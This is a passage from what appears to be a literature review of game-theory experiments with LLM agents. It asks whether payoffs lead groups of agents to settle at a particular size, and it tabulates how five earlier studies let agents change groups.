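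Other researchers study agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) cites work by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi on partner selection as a source of cooperation, and several studies of players who can opt out of a social dilemma. Much of this literature uses the two-player prisoner's dilemma, which is suited to studying how long a partnership lasts but not how large a group will be.

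### Group size as a result

In most experiments on AI agents, the researchers fix the size of the group. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) chose groups of three because that is the smallest size that allows interactions beyond pairs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and compared groups of 4 and 64. It found that when agents copy the highest-earning strategies, large groups tend to get poor results. This is evidence about how well groups of a given size cooperate, but the agents did not choose the size.

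Agents could change groups or partners in five of the experiments above, but none of these experiments had payoffs that favoured an intermediate group size.

| Experiment | How membership changes | What the payoffs favour |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any agent may move | Being alone |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Agents choose between two open groups | No particular size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents form groups by mutual consent | No particular size |
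| Fardnia and colleagues | Agents drop and add partners | As many cooperative partners as possible |
| Cross and colleagues | Two votes exclude an agent for one round | The full group of four, if all contribute |

These experiments therefore do not show whether groups of AI agents would settle at the size theory predicts. Charness and Yang's experiment would be worth repeating with agents, because its two sets of payoffs led people to form groups of very different sizes.

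Such a test would need agents based on different models, because when every player is a copy of the same model, agents that respond to the stakes can behave exactly like agents that follow a fixed rule (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026). If groups stayed the same size under both sets of payoffs, a fixed habit would be the more likely explanation, and a designer could not rely on payoffs alone to change the size.
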